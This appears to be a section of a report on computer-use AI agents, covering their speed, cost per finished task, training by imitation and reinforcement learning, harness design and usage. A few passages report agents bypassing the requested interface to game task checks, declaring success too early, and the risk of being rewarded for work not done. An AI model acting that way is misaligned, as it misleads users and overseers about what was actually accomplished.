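*T = N × (t<sub>observe</sub> + t<sub>think</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> + t<sub>wait</sub>)*

*N* is the number of steps. The four times cover taking and sending a screenshot, running the model, carrying out the action and waiting for the program to respond.

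OS-Omni provides a human baseline of about three seconds per action (an average of 67.5 actions in 201 seconds), including time spent reading and thinking. The pace ranged from 1.8 seconds per action on macOS to 4.5 on Android. Shen and colleagues attribute such differences to how quickly each platform responds, how long apps take to start and how much people have to check.

### From seconds per step to minutes per task

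Much of the time an agent spends on a step can pass before the model does any work. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, breaks down the delay in two existing test environments. In Gym-Anything, a click takes 2.80 seconds from start to finish, including 2.10 seconds of fixed pauses, 0.50 for the screenshot and 0.15 for the click itself. The original OSWorld harness also pauses for two seconds after every action.

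At the human pace of three seconds per action, that leaves about 0.2 seconds for the model's computation. Published timings for models are far longer. In January, Yutori (2026) reported averages of 3.6 seconds per step for its own browser model, n1, 6.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yutori was advertising n1, but measurements by others are similar. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step for phone agents built on models of about eight billion parameters. In *PastForward* (2026), a model running on the phone took a median of 8.3 seconds, followed by a two-second wait for the screen.

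The table applies these figures to an average-length OS-Omni task. It combines Yutori's 7.8 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, treated as thinking time alone, with the 2.8 seconds for a click in Gym-Anything, and assumes that the agent needs no more actions than a person.

| Who does the task | Steps | Seconds per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 67.5 | 3.0 | 3 min 21 s |
| Agent, one action per step | 67.5 | 10.6 | 11 min 56 s |
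| The same agent without fixed pauses | 67.5 | 8.5 | 9 min 34 s |
| The same agent with a model twice as fast | 67.5 | 6.7 | 7 min 33 s |
| The same agent with two actions per step | 33.8 | 10.8 | 6 min 3 s |
| The same agent with all three changes | 33.8 | 4.8 | 2 min 41 s |

All three changes together make the agent as fast as the person, though no single one does. The pauses give the program time to finish responding, so without them the agent may see a half-loaded page and click again. A better harness would wait until the screen stops changing instead of always waiting two seconds.

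Speeding up one part of an agent can also leave another part as the main source of delay. *GUI-JEPA* gives the example of V-Droid, a phone agent that chooses an action in 0.7 seconds. A full step still takes 4.3 seconds, because using GPT-4 to update the agent's notes on the task takes three seconds.

### Where the time went in 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, June 2025) was the first detailed study of where computer-use agents lose time. The researchers ran Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the planning, and a smaller model found where to click.

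The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a typical user can do in under 30 seconds. Creating a restricted user account took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or roughly 48 seconds per step.

Planning the next action and checking whether the last one had worked took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the program. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took only a few percent. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model its whole history at each step. At step 10, the model had to process the previous nine screenshots and the plans and comments that went with them.

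Abhyankar and colleagues then worked out how many steps the tasks needed. Two computer science students wrote a direct route for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and tested it on the virtual machine. They also recorded which actions a user could perform without looking at the screen again. In LibreOffice Calc, for instance, the average task needed 13.6 single actions but 5.9 groups of actions, because a user can click a cell, type a formula and fill the column after looking at the screen once.

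To combine success with efficiency, the researchers gave each successful run credit equal to the necessary steps divided by the steps taken. An agent that finishes a six-step task in 12 steps earns half a point, and an agent that fails earns nothing. These are the results for the four best agents:

| Agent | Success rate | Efficiency-weighted, single actions | Efficiency-weighted, grouped actions |
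|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| InfantAgent | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The researchers contrast the best success rate, 42.5%, with the best grouped score, their strictest measure, of 17.4%, but those figures belong to different agents. UI-TARS-1.5 had a success rate of 42.5% and a grouped score of 14.3%, while Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had 41.4% and 17.4%. An agent that can take only one action per step loses credit on the grouped score even when it follows a perfect route. The researchers estimate that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

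An extended version of the study, *OSWorld-Human* (2026), added a second agent, GTA1, which uses OpenAI's o3 to generate several possible actions at each step and a judge to choose one. Planning took about 75% of its time and judging 22.5%. GTA1 took almost twice as long as Agent S2 to create the restricted account, with only four more steps. More planning and judging at each step can therefore slow an agent more than taking extra steps does.

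Bad clicks still wasted time. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the plan was right but the agent kept clicking in the wrong place. It once used all 100 steps trying to press a blue "Open" button in Visual Studio Code.

### What has become faster

OpenAI recently reported that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, 47% less than the roughly 75 minutes GPT-5.6 Sol took. Astra also had the higher partial score, so it didn't save time simply by giving up earlier. But OpenAI simulated the delays instead of timing ordinary use, and it tested only the tasks that work without internet access.

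OpenAI also reported that Astra completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times as fast as users could with Sol. This compares two complete products. OpenAI had rebuilt the harness for Codex, its agent software, partly to speed up computer use, and Astra ran in the new version, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in the AI newsletter thezvi that Claude Fable 5.2 writes output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, which cuts writing time by at most 23%. If writing takes three quarters of each step, the whole task becomes up to about 17% shorter. For double the price, customers can also run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed or OpenAI's Astra at up to twice its normal speed.

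Batching actions reduces the number of steps. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps when it took one action at a time and 103 when it could batch them. It also finished slightly more tasks with batching.

Batching probably reduced the time per task by less than the 46% drop in steps. The model's output fell only 14%, from 259,500 tokens per task to 224,000, so the model wrote almost as much in fewer, longer turns. Its requests to click, type or look rose from 190 to 482. If the harness paused for its usual three seconds after each one, the pauses alone took about 24 minutes per task with batching and under ten without. Batching also halved Opus 4.7's steps, from 318 to 161, but left its output at about 150,000 tokens.

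The amount a model writes may affect how long a task takes more than the number of steps does. GPT-5.5 took about as many steps as the batched Opus 4.8 but wrote only 37,100 tokens per task. If both models wrote 50 tokens per second, GPT-5.5 would spend about 12 minutes writing per task and Opus 4.8 about 75.

Agents have clearly become faster since 2025, but the size of the speedup is much less certain than the size of the gain in scores. The independent measurements cover harness delays, phone agents or older systems, while the whole-task times for Astra and Sol come from the company that sells them.

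### Agents against people

Comparing Astra's 40 minutes with the 1.6 hours that a skilled person needs for the median OSWorld 2.0 task gives only a rough idea of their relative speed. OpenAI's figure for Astra is an average over part of the test, while the human figure is a median over all of it. A few very long tasks raise an average much more than a median, so the two figures could differ even if the agent and the person worked at the same speed.

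The bigger problem is that the human figure is the time per completed task, while the agent's is the time per attempt, including failures. OpenAI gives no strict score for Astra, but if Astra completes less than about 42% of the tasks, it runs for more than 96 minutes per completed task. GPT-5.6 Sol takes 75 minutes per attempt and has a strict score of 27.3% from Snorkel. Together these imply about four and a half hours per completed task, although the two figures come from different versions of the test.

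Employees don't have to wait while an agent runs. A 40-minute run may not matter if they start it before lunch or run ten agents at once. It matters much more when someone is watching the screen or needs the result before doing anything else.

Agents also compare better with people on long tasks than on short ones. Long tasks involve reading documents and calculating, which a model can do quickly, and an agent can sometimes replace hundreds of clicks with a script. A short task in an unfamiliar program consists mostly of looking and clicking, and a person needs only about three seconds per action.

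### When the screen changes first

A slow agent can fail at tasks it would complete if it were faster. In the OSWorld 2.0 hotel-booking task with the drifting pop-up, for example, the agent sees the close button and correctly decides to click it, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

Suppose a button is 40 pixels wide and moves 20 pixels per second. A click aimed at its center misses if it arrives more than one second after the screenshot. After eight seconds, the button has moved 160 pixels. Better grounding wouldn't help, because the agent correctly located the button in a screenshot that was out of date.

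*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) separates four moments that a single delay figure does not show: when the screen changes, when the agent observes the change, when the agent commits to a decision and when the computer receives the action. An agent may miss a change, act on old information or make the right decision too late. A faster model helps with only some of these failures.

For example, a harness that waits 2.1 seconds before taking its screenshot will never record a warning that fades after 2 seconds, however fast the model is. The harness needs to take screenshots sooner or more often. For the drifting pop-up, the agent needs to act sooner or predict where the button will be. Planning several actions ahead saves time but can make the agent more likely to miss the button, because the later clicks still rely on the old screenshot.

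Agents can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a program to handle the part that requires speed. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes how its agent Sai played the dinosaur game in OSWorld 2.0. Sai measured the obstacles' speed and its own input delay, then wrote a loop that watched the screen and pressed the key. The loop made 96 clean jumps in 93 seconds and scored almost six times the target. This works when the rules are simple enough to program in advance, but it would be much harder if the agent had to follow a live conversation or respond to an unexpected warning.

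### The price of a finished task

The cost of a finished task depends on both the cost of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs *c* and the agent finishes a share *p* of its tasks, each finished task costs *c/p* on average. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt and finished 20.6% of the workflows, so each finished workflow cost about $351.

The table gives the same calculation for other agents on OSWorld 2.0. The costs for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Sai come from Simular. The cost for StateAct comes from *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study that ran Opus 4.8 in a different harness.

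| Agent | Cost per attempt | Strict score | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $26.62 | 23.1% | $115 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $23.70 | 31.4% | $75 |
| Sai | $15.70 | 28.3% | $56 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |
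| Claude Opus 4.8 in StateAct | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 |

The figure for Opus 5 is approximate because it combines Simular's cost with Snorkel's strict score. Even so, Opus 5 finished more tasks than Opus 4.8 at about a third of the cost per attempt, so the cost per finished task fell nearly fivefold within a few months.

The harness made an even larger difference. StateAct used the same model as the top row, but each finished task cost one-twelfth as much, even though StateAct took more model turns per task (155 instead of 103). Most of those turns involved code and text instead of screenshots, and helper agents started with a short history instead of the full one. StateAct used the screen in only 28 of the 108 tasks, so its low cost doesn't mean that clicking through programs has become cheap.

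Cost per finished task is an average over a large batch of mixed tasks. It doesn't give the price of completing a particular task, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same ones. MiniMax M3 does better than Sai on this measure, but it finishes only about five of the 108 workflows, and an employer who needed the rest couldn't get them by paying for more attempts.

By October, Sai's cost per attempt had fallen to $14.34 and its strict score had risen 13.5 points to 41.7%, which cut the cost per finished task from $56 to $34. However, the October result comes from OSWorld 2.1, the benchmark's latest release, and the earlier one from an older release. Snorkel's two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort have strict scores 12.9 points apart, and the higher one probably also comes from 2.1, because its partial score matches the one Simular quotes for Opus 5 on that release. The similar gains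 suggest that 2.1 is easier to pass, perhaps because it has fewer faulty checks, so Sai has probably improved less than the drop in cost implies. Simular also ran the evaluation itself and, as Steel.dev notes, co-authored the benchmark.

Costs for the strongest models of late 2026 are harder to find. Mowshowitz lists a strict OSWorld 2.1 score of 55% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 53% for the best earlier Claude model, but gives no cost per task. To match Sai's $34, an attempt by Fable 5.2 would have to cost less than $19.

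At the cheap end, Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports $1.46 per task and a partial score of 65.2% for a model with 27 billion parameters, but gives no strict score. If n2 finished only one task in ten, each finished task would cost about $15, less than half Sai's latest figure. An independent test of n2 would be very informative.

### Why the last points cost most

In the June results, the higher-scoring models produced far more output. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% with 37,100 tokens per task, about 2,900 per percentage point. Opus 4.7 scored 5.2 points higher, using roughly 22,000 more tokens per task for each additional point. Opus 4.8 scored another 2.4 points higher, at roughly 31,000 more tokens per additional point. These are different models, so the figures don't show how one model's score would change if it thought for longer.

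On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, more reasoning effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 make more progress on tasks but not finish more of them. Raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the cost from $14.40 to $22.30 per task and the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%. The strict score, which counts only finished tasks, fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

Allowing more steps can be equally wasteful. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 steps to 500 didn't increase the number of tasks it finished, but it raised the cost of a finished task from about $134 to $196.

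Long runs are expensive partly because agents keep rereading their history. If each step adds the same amount to that history, the total read grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the cost of reading. *OSWorld-Human* found this pattern in GTA1. The study reports an average cost of $2.43 per task for GTA1, but its token counts and prices add up to about $7.90. On those figures, reading accounted for 69% of the cost and writing for the rest. Agents can limit the growth by summarizing old steps or by reusing stored calculations for text the model has already read. Simular credits both techniques for part of Sai's lower cost.

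### When an agent is worth its price

An employer has to compare these costs with the price of having a person do the work. Suppose a failed attempt saves no human effort, because someone has to start again. If a person's time for the task costs *h* and checking the agent's result costs *v*, using the agent saves money only when

*c + v < p × h*

At an assumed $40 per hour, a 1.6-hour task costs $64 to do by hand. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks in June, so an average attempt saved about $13 of human work but cost $72. In Sai's August result, an average attempt saved about $18 and cost $15.70, and the difference would pay for less than four minutes of checking. The difference would pay for 14 minutes with StateAct and about 18 minutes with Sai's October result.

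Those margins are optimistic in one respect, because agents finish short workflows more often than long ones. The tasks they complete would therefore have taken a person less than 1.6 hours on average. But a partly completed task can save some work if the person can see where the agent stopped. Checking time is harder to reduce. An OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 requirements, and someone who doesn't know which one the agent missed may need more than 18 minutes to find it.

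## What makes agents improve

Commercial models change in many ways between releases, and their developers publish little about the training. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a higher score what caused it, or whether the same cause can produce the next gain. Open studies that change one thing at a time are more useful for identifying causes, though most train models far smaller than the leading ones.

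### Learning from recordings of people

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. People work on a computer while a program records them, and a model learns to predict each action from the screen that came before it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released 22,625 such recordings from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps each.

Raw recordings need a lot of preparation. A single task can contain thousands of small mouse movements and key presses, which the researchers' software merged into clicks, drags and typed text. Each action also needs a matching screenshot. The software used the last distinct frame before the mouse began to move, because by the moment of the click the pointer is already over the button, which reveals the answer.

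A model trained to imitate about 27,000 recordings of people using computers completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings showed what people did but not why, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the reasoning behind each step and pointed out any mistakes. Training then included reasoning about how to recover from mistakes but did not teach the model to copy them. With about the same number of recordings, this method raised the success rate to 18.5%.

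More recordings helped too. The model completed 9.8% of the tasks with 7,000 recordings, all from Ubuntu, and 18.5% with 20,000, most of them from Windows and macOS. Some of what an agent learns on one system therefore carries over to another.

That gain is about 4.5 points for each doubling of the data. If the rate held, the same small model would need roughly 1.6 million recordings to reach 45%. Wang and colleagues reached 45.0% by training a much larger 72-billion-parameter model, which had scored 5.0% beforehand. They also added 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so the recordings of people don't account for all of the improvement.

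*ScaleCUA*, from September 2025, reduced the need for human work by letting programs explore software on their own. A simple program that chose its actions at random reached a wider variety of screens than AI models did, because the models kept taking similar paths. The collection had 19,000 action sequences from six platforms, some recorded by experts, and 17.1 million grounding examples. Training on it raised the success rate on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, by 26.6 points to 47.4%. The researchers considered purely manual collection far too expensive to scale, and warned that recordings go out of date as software changes.

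### Copying a stronger agent

A year later, a stronger agent could supply the demonstrations. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt thousands of automatically checked tasks and kept the runs that passed. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with only four billion parameters, to imitate those runs.

| Platform | Training samples | Before training | After training |
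|---|---|---|---|
| Linux desktop | 5,000 | 27.1% | 44.8% |
| Browser | About 2,000 | 14.8% | 60.0% |
| Phone | About 1,000 | 13.9% | 26.8% |

In both columns the model reasons before it acts. The study's headline figures use a starting score without reasoning, which makes the browser gain look even larger, from 4.4% to 60.0%. Leaving GPT-5.5's written reasoning out of the training lowered the trained model's score by 7.6 points on the desktop and 11.3 points in the browser.

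The small model roughly matched the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA model of 2025. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because it started from a better base model and its evaluation left out OSWorld's impossible tasks. Still, a developer with modest resources can now get an agent that would have been among the best open ones a year earlier.

However, copying mainly spreads existing ability. GPT-5.5 scored 67.9% on the same desktop tasks, 23 points more than the agent trained to copy it. A company with the strongest agent has no better one to copy, so this method can't account for much of the improvement in the best agents.

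### Practice with automatic checks

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts at a task, without needing a teacher. A script checks each result, and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. For the invoice task, the training system would put an email with a new amount in a mock inbox, let the agent work, check the form's database and then reset everything for another try. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a common interface for loading data into practice applications, inspecting and resetting them, and keeping simultaneous sessions separate.

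One widely used method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its training signal is

*A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − m) / s*

where *m* is the average reward of the group and *s* is its standard deviation. Attempts that do better than average have a positive signal, and the model becomes more likely to repeat their choices. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from.

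This makes the choice of tasks important. Suppose an agent attempts each task eight times, with a pass/fail check. If its success rate is 50%, the eight attempts include both successes and failures about 99% of the time. At a success rate of 2%, that falls to 15%, and most of the computing is wasted. A July 2026 project also called *ScaleCUA*, unrelated to the earlier one, therefore tracks a running success rate for every task and concentrates on tasks the model can sometimes do.

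Zhou and colleagues' first attempt at reinforcement learning on the desktop produced no improvement, probably because the model had already learned those tasks from GPT-5.5. After they switched to 814 new office tasks, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 32.8% to 38.6%. In the browser, practice on 494 tasks raised the success rate from 60.0% to 72.8%. On phones, the average reward, which includes partial credit, rose from 34.6% to 46.7%.

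These gains came on top of what the model had learned by imitation, and each run needed only one server with eight graphics processors. But the desktop and phone tests used the same applications as the training, such as LibreOffice, so the study doesn't show whether the agent also became better at programs it had never seen.

Long workflows are harder to practice. Qwen3.5-4B averaged only 0.7% of the points on OSWorld 2.1, so even partial credit would give it little to learn from. The 2026 *ScaleCUA* stops each attempt after 50 turns, while leading agents average more than 300 steps on OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Stronger models succeed often enough to learn from longer work, but each attempt takes more time and money. *Qwen-CUA* keeps some high-quality demonstrations for behavior an agent is unlikely to discover by trial and error.

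The supply of checkable tasks also limits training. A program can often check a mathematics problem by comparing answers, but a computer task needs an instruction, a prepared machine and a script that recognizes every acceptable result. *CUA-Gym* (2026) uses coding agents to produce all three together, work that used to require experts. An AI judge could score almost any task without a special script, but its mistakes can destabilize training.

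Automatic task writing has greatly increased the supply of training tasks. *CUA-Lite* collects about 36,000 desktop training tasks, compared with OSWorld's 369 test tasks. Improving the quality of tasks is harder. Zhou and colleagues did not fully audit their checks of whether tasks were completed, so the agent may sometimes have been rewarded for work it hadn't done. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks, which were written by people. Training on tasks with such errors teaches the agent something false.

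*OSWorld 2.0* also tried using an AI model to propose long workflows, but the proposals often had unrealistic documents, combined unrelated operations or left loopholes in the scoring. The team kept the method only as a source of ideas. This was one team's experience, and coding agents have improved since, but having thousands of short tasks doesn't guarantee a similar supply of realistic long ones.

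### Why Linux and mock websites improve first

Reinforcement learning needs many copies of the same software running at once. In November 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) described OSGym, a university project that could run more than 1,000 copies of an operating system in parallel on an academic budget. Linux is particularly easy to copy because its license allows copying and containers can share the core of the host's operating system. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt OSWorld's desktop as a container and compared it with the original virtual machine.

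| Cost of one copy | Virtual machine | Container |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Starting time | 29.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% | 1.4% |

Based on idle memory alone, a server with 1.8 terabytes of memory could hold about 470 of the virtual machines or 3,000 of the containers. The practical limit would be lower, because working programs need more memory and processor time. Models also scored similarly in the containers and the virtual machines, with an average difference of 2.7 points across 13 models.

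Mock websites have similar advantages. A real shop can't cancel a thousand practice orders every hour, and it may block visitors that behave like bots, so Zhou and colleagues trained on offline copies of websites. Their desktop containers work only for Linux, though, so Windows still needs virtual machines and Android needs an emulator.

Their list of training tasks reflects these costs, with about 36,000 tasks for Linux desktops, 292,092 for the web, 160 templates for phones, and none for Windows, macOS or iOS. Agents' results on the six platforms of OS-Omni broadly followed the same order. Commercial developers have private environments, so the list can't prove that a lack of practice causes the gap, but it makes that explanation more likely.

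Apple's systems are the most awkward to run in large numbers. Apple's older license for macOS 10.12 allowed at most two extra copies in virtual machines on each Mac, so a developer would have needed 500 Macs to run 1,000 virtual copies.

OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Mac minis and Mac Studios in recent months, partly to train computer-use agents, according to a report by The Information that TechRepublic covered on 31 August in *OpenAI Purchases Tens of Thousands of Mac minis, Mac Studios* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly renting Mac minis through Amazon's cloud service. Neither OpenAI nor Apple had confirmed the number, according to NDTV Profit's *Why Is Chat-GPT Maker OpenAI Buying Tens Of Thousands Of Apple Mac Minis?*

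TechRepublic says these machines are appealing largely because of their memory design. A simpler reason to use them for training agents is that macOS has to run on Apple hardware. If the report is right, OpenAI is spending heavily to close a gap that its cheaper environments couldn't, and agents' scores on macOS should soon rise faster than their scores on Linux. If they don't, something other than a lack of practice is holding agents back.

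### The same model in a better harness

Developers can also improve an agent without training its model. *LongHorizon-Harness*, from Alibaba, divides the work among three roles that normally use the same model. A manager keeps a list of requirements and known facts and chooses the next subtask. An executor carries it out, starting with a fresh memory. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and only the facts it confirms go on the manager's list.

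The arrangement targets two common weaknesses: losing track of the task and reporting success too early. In one test, an agent in an ordinary harness detected that a dialog box in the network tool Wireshark was not responding, but it kept trying for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the manager recorded the problem and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

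The table compares this harness and Salesforce's StateAct with ordinary harnesses. Both harnesses in a row use the same model, and each score is the share of tasks fully completed.

| New harness | Model | Test | Ordinary harness | New harness's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
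| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 26.9% |
| StateAct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld 2.0 | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 77.3% | 78.4% |

The first row is the strongest evidence. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix screen work with commands, and the researchers ran both versions themselves with the same permissions. The 29-point gain is also too large to be luck. Terminal-Bench uses only the command line, so the second row is evidence that better organization helps agents in general, but not that it helps them use screens.

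The OSWorld 2.0 results are weaker evidence. The test's developers did the ordinary runs of Qwen 3.7-Plus and Opus 4.7, which took one screen action at a time, while *LongHorizon-Harness* could also send work to the command line. Some of the gain may come from using code. For StateAct with Opus 4.8, the improvement of about seven tasks out of 108 could be partly chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for its roughly ninefold lower cost per attempt.

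Checking everything can use a lot of tokens. LongHorizon-Harness used 2.3 times as many as the ordinary harness on WeaveBench. But on 17 of that test's game tasks, it reduced Opus 4.7's use from 16.5 million tokens per task to 11.1 million, while Qwen's rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. The stronger model probably needed fewer repeated attempts, so this kind of harness may use fewer tokens as models improve.

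A harness can improve an agent only so much. StateAct also has an independent checker, which receives the original request and the finished work but not the agent's account of it. The checker can find a missing file or an unsaved change, but it is much worse at detecting a wrong amount, because it may misread the source in the same way as the agent. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it received. Only six of the 28 tasks it sent back for correction ended in success.

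Yang and colleagues attributed 38 of StateAct's 79 unfinished tasks mainly to reasoning mistakes, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. Better models are most likely to fix those. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, where there is less to keep track of, StateAct gained only about one point. Improving harness design will therefore probably bring further large gains on long workflows, but not indefinitely.

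### Code or clicks

StateAct's main agent works through a command line, Python and a file editor, and can't click. A browser assistant handles web pages, mainly by reading their structure instead of screenshots. The main agent hands a subtask to a separate screen-control assistant only when it finds no other way. It called that assistant on just 1.1% of its steps, which suggests that skill with a mouse may matter less and less.

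One argument for having agents use code is that it gives them information a screenshot can't. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and a screenshot looks the same in both cases. Rows can also be hidden or off the screen. A script can read the stored contents exactly and change them without first finding the right cell on the screen. The advantage grows over hundreds of steps, since each misread figure can spoil the work that depends on it.

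Yang and colleagues gave the main agent direct control of the screen and removed the specialized assistant. The agent still had its code tools, but the share of tasks it finished fell from 26.9% to 18.5%. Apparently, an agent that can always click will sometimes do so when a script would work better.

But the 1.1% figure understates the importance of screen control, because a single call can lead to dozens of actions by the assistant. With those actions included, screen work made up about 11% of all model turns. A version with only a command line finished 15.7% of the tasks, but it also lacked the other assistants and the final check, so its low score can't be attributed entirely to the lack of screen control.

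A better test kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent but replaced the screen-control assistant with a weaker 31-billion-parameter model that is poor at long screen tasks. The change made almost no difference on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0 the number of finished tasks fell from 29 to 20. Even agents that rarely need the screen may fail many long tasks if they use it badly.

For some tasks, an agent has no good alternative to looking at the screen. An agent that edits a photograph or lays out a poster has to see the result, and scripts can't operate some dialog boxes. Even when an agent can bypass the interface, doing so may not accomplish what the user asked. One WeaveBench task required applying heading styles through LibreOffice's menus. One agent edited the document's underlying code instead, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. The agent in LongHorizon-Harness used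 the menus and scored 0.89.

Limited access is the other obstacle. Test machines usually let an agent run commands freely, and *LongHorizon-Harness* had full administrator rights in its WeaveBench runs. An office worker's locked-down laptop may allow neither. *ScaleCUA* notes that iOS doesn't let outside software read the layout of the screen. An agent that uses a remote desktop to operate an old company program without an API has only the screen image, the mouse and the keyboard.

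Agent developers are preparing for software that agents can control with code and for software they can operate only through the screen. *RecreationWorld* (2026) provides training environments in which agents combine screen control with code, and reports that the developers of Qwen-CUA tested it with a command line as well as with screenshots alone. Code will probably take over more of the routine work wherever programs allow it. Screen control would then matter mostly for the remaining software, which includes some of the programs that companies most want to automate.

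### The case that larger models are a dead end

Steelman Labs, a small company, takes nearly the opposite view from StateAct's developers. Its essay *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argues that agents turn to code because they are bad at using interfaces. One of its examples is the OSWorld 2.0 hotel booking that GPT-5.5 made without using the buttons. Steelman Labs considers such workarounds much harder than clicking, and concludes that companies "use trillion-scale reasoners to work around clicks".

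In an essay, Steelman Labs calls larger models and more tokens a dead end. It points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reaction time and mouse control. People complete more than 95% of them, while AI models complete far fewer. The company proposes having one model plan while a faster one controls the mouse and keyboard. It is developing such a controller, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay includes a demonstration video but no test scores for the product.

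Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay says that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but the test's developers counted bypasses in fewer than half of the tasks for each of the two models they checked. They may have left out harmless scripts, because they were looking for risky behavior. The essay also points out that agents spend most of their actions on looking and clicking, but that doesn't show that clicking causes their mistakes. A person filling in a long form would also spend most of their actions this way.

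StateAct's costs also contradict the claim that using the interface directly would be cheaper, at least with today's models. *OSWorld 2.0*, the source of much of the essay's evidence, differs from the essay by attributing failures to poor tracking and checking of the work, not basic screen control. It agrees with Steelman Labs, however, that progress depends less on larger models or longer runs than on other improvements, including the ability to handle moving screens.

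Results since July count against the strong version of the argument. Zhou and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI models at the same reasoning setting, using the usual cycle of screenshots and actions that Steelman Labs wants to replace. The OSWorld 2.1 figures must include partial credit, because some models in the same comparison scored less than one completed task is worth.

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.1 | Windows tasks | Phone tasks (MobileGym) |
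|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 38.6% | 66.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.3% | 43.9% | 70.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 80.9% |

The score on long workflows rose by 24 points without a new kind of controller, but Astra did worse than its predecessor on Windows. The best strict score has more than doubled from the 20.6% cited in the essay, though changes to the test may account for some of the gain.

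It is unclear whether larger models caused this, because OpenAI doesn't publish their size. Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the OSWorld score from 27.0% to 48.9%. A newer Qwen3.8 model of the same size as the larger one scored 59.2%. Size and better training both helped on short tasks, but they made little difference on OSWorld 2.1, where all of these models scored below 3%.

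The objection to using more tokens is better supported. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on every kind of platform with medium reasoning effort than with none, but very high effort added little more. This fits the June results, in which each extra point took many more tokens.

The essay may also be right about speed. None of these comparisons measures how well an agent handles a screen that changes while it is choosing its next action. A small, fast controller could help with that even if larger models keep improving at everything else.

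## Computer-use agents in actual use

The best single-model score on short desktop tasks roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026. Published usage figures don't show a matching rise for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Overall use of AI agents has grown very fast, but most of it involves writing and running code, and the companies with the data seldom count screen control separately.

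### An agent that lost most of its users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use a browser on a subscriber's behalf, in July 2025. The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, about 11% of paying subscribers, and had fewer than one million a few months later. OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that included all 680 million weekly users, most of whom didn't pay, the peak was about 0.6%.

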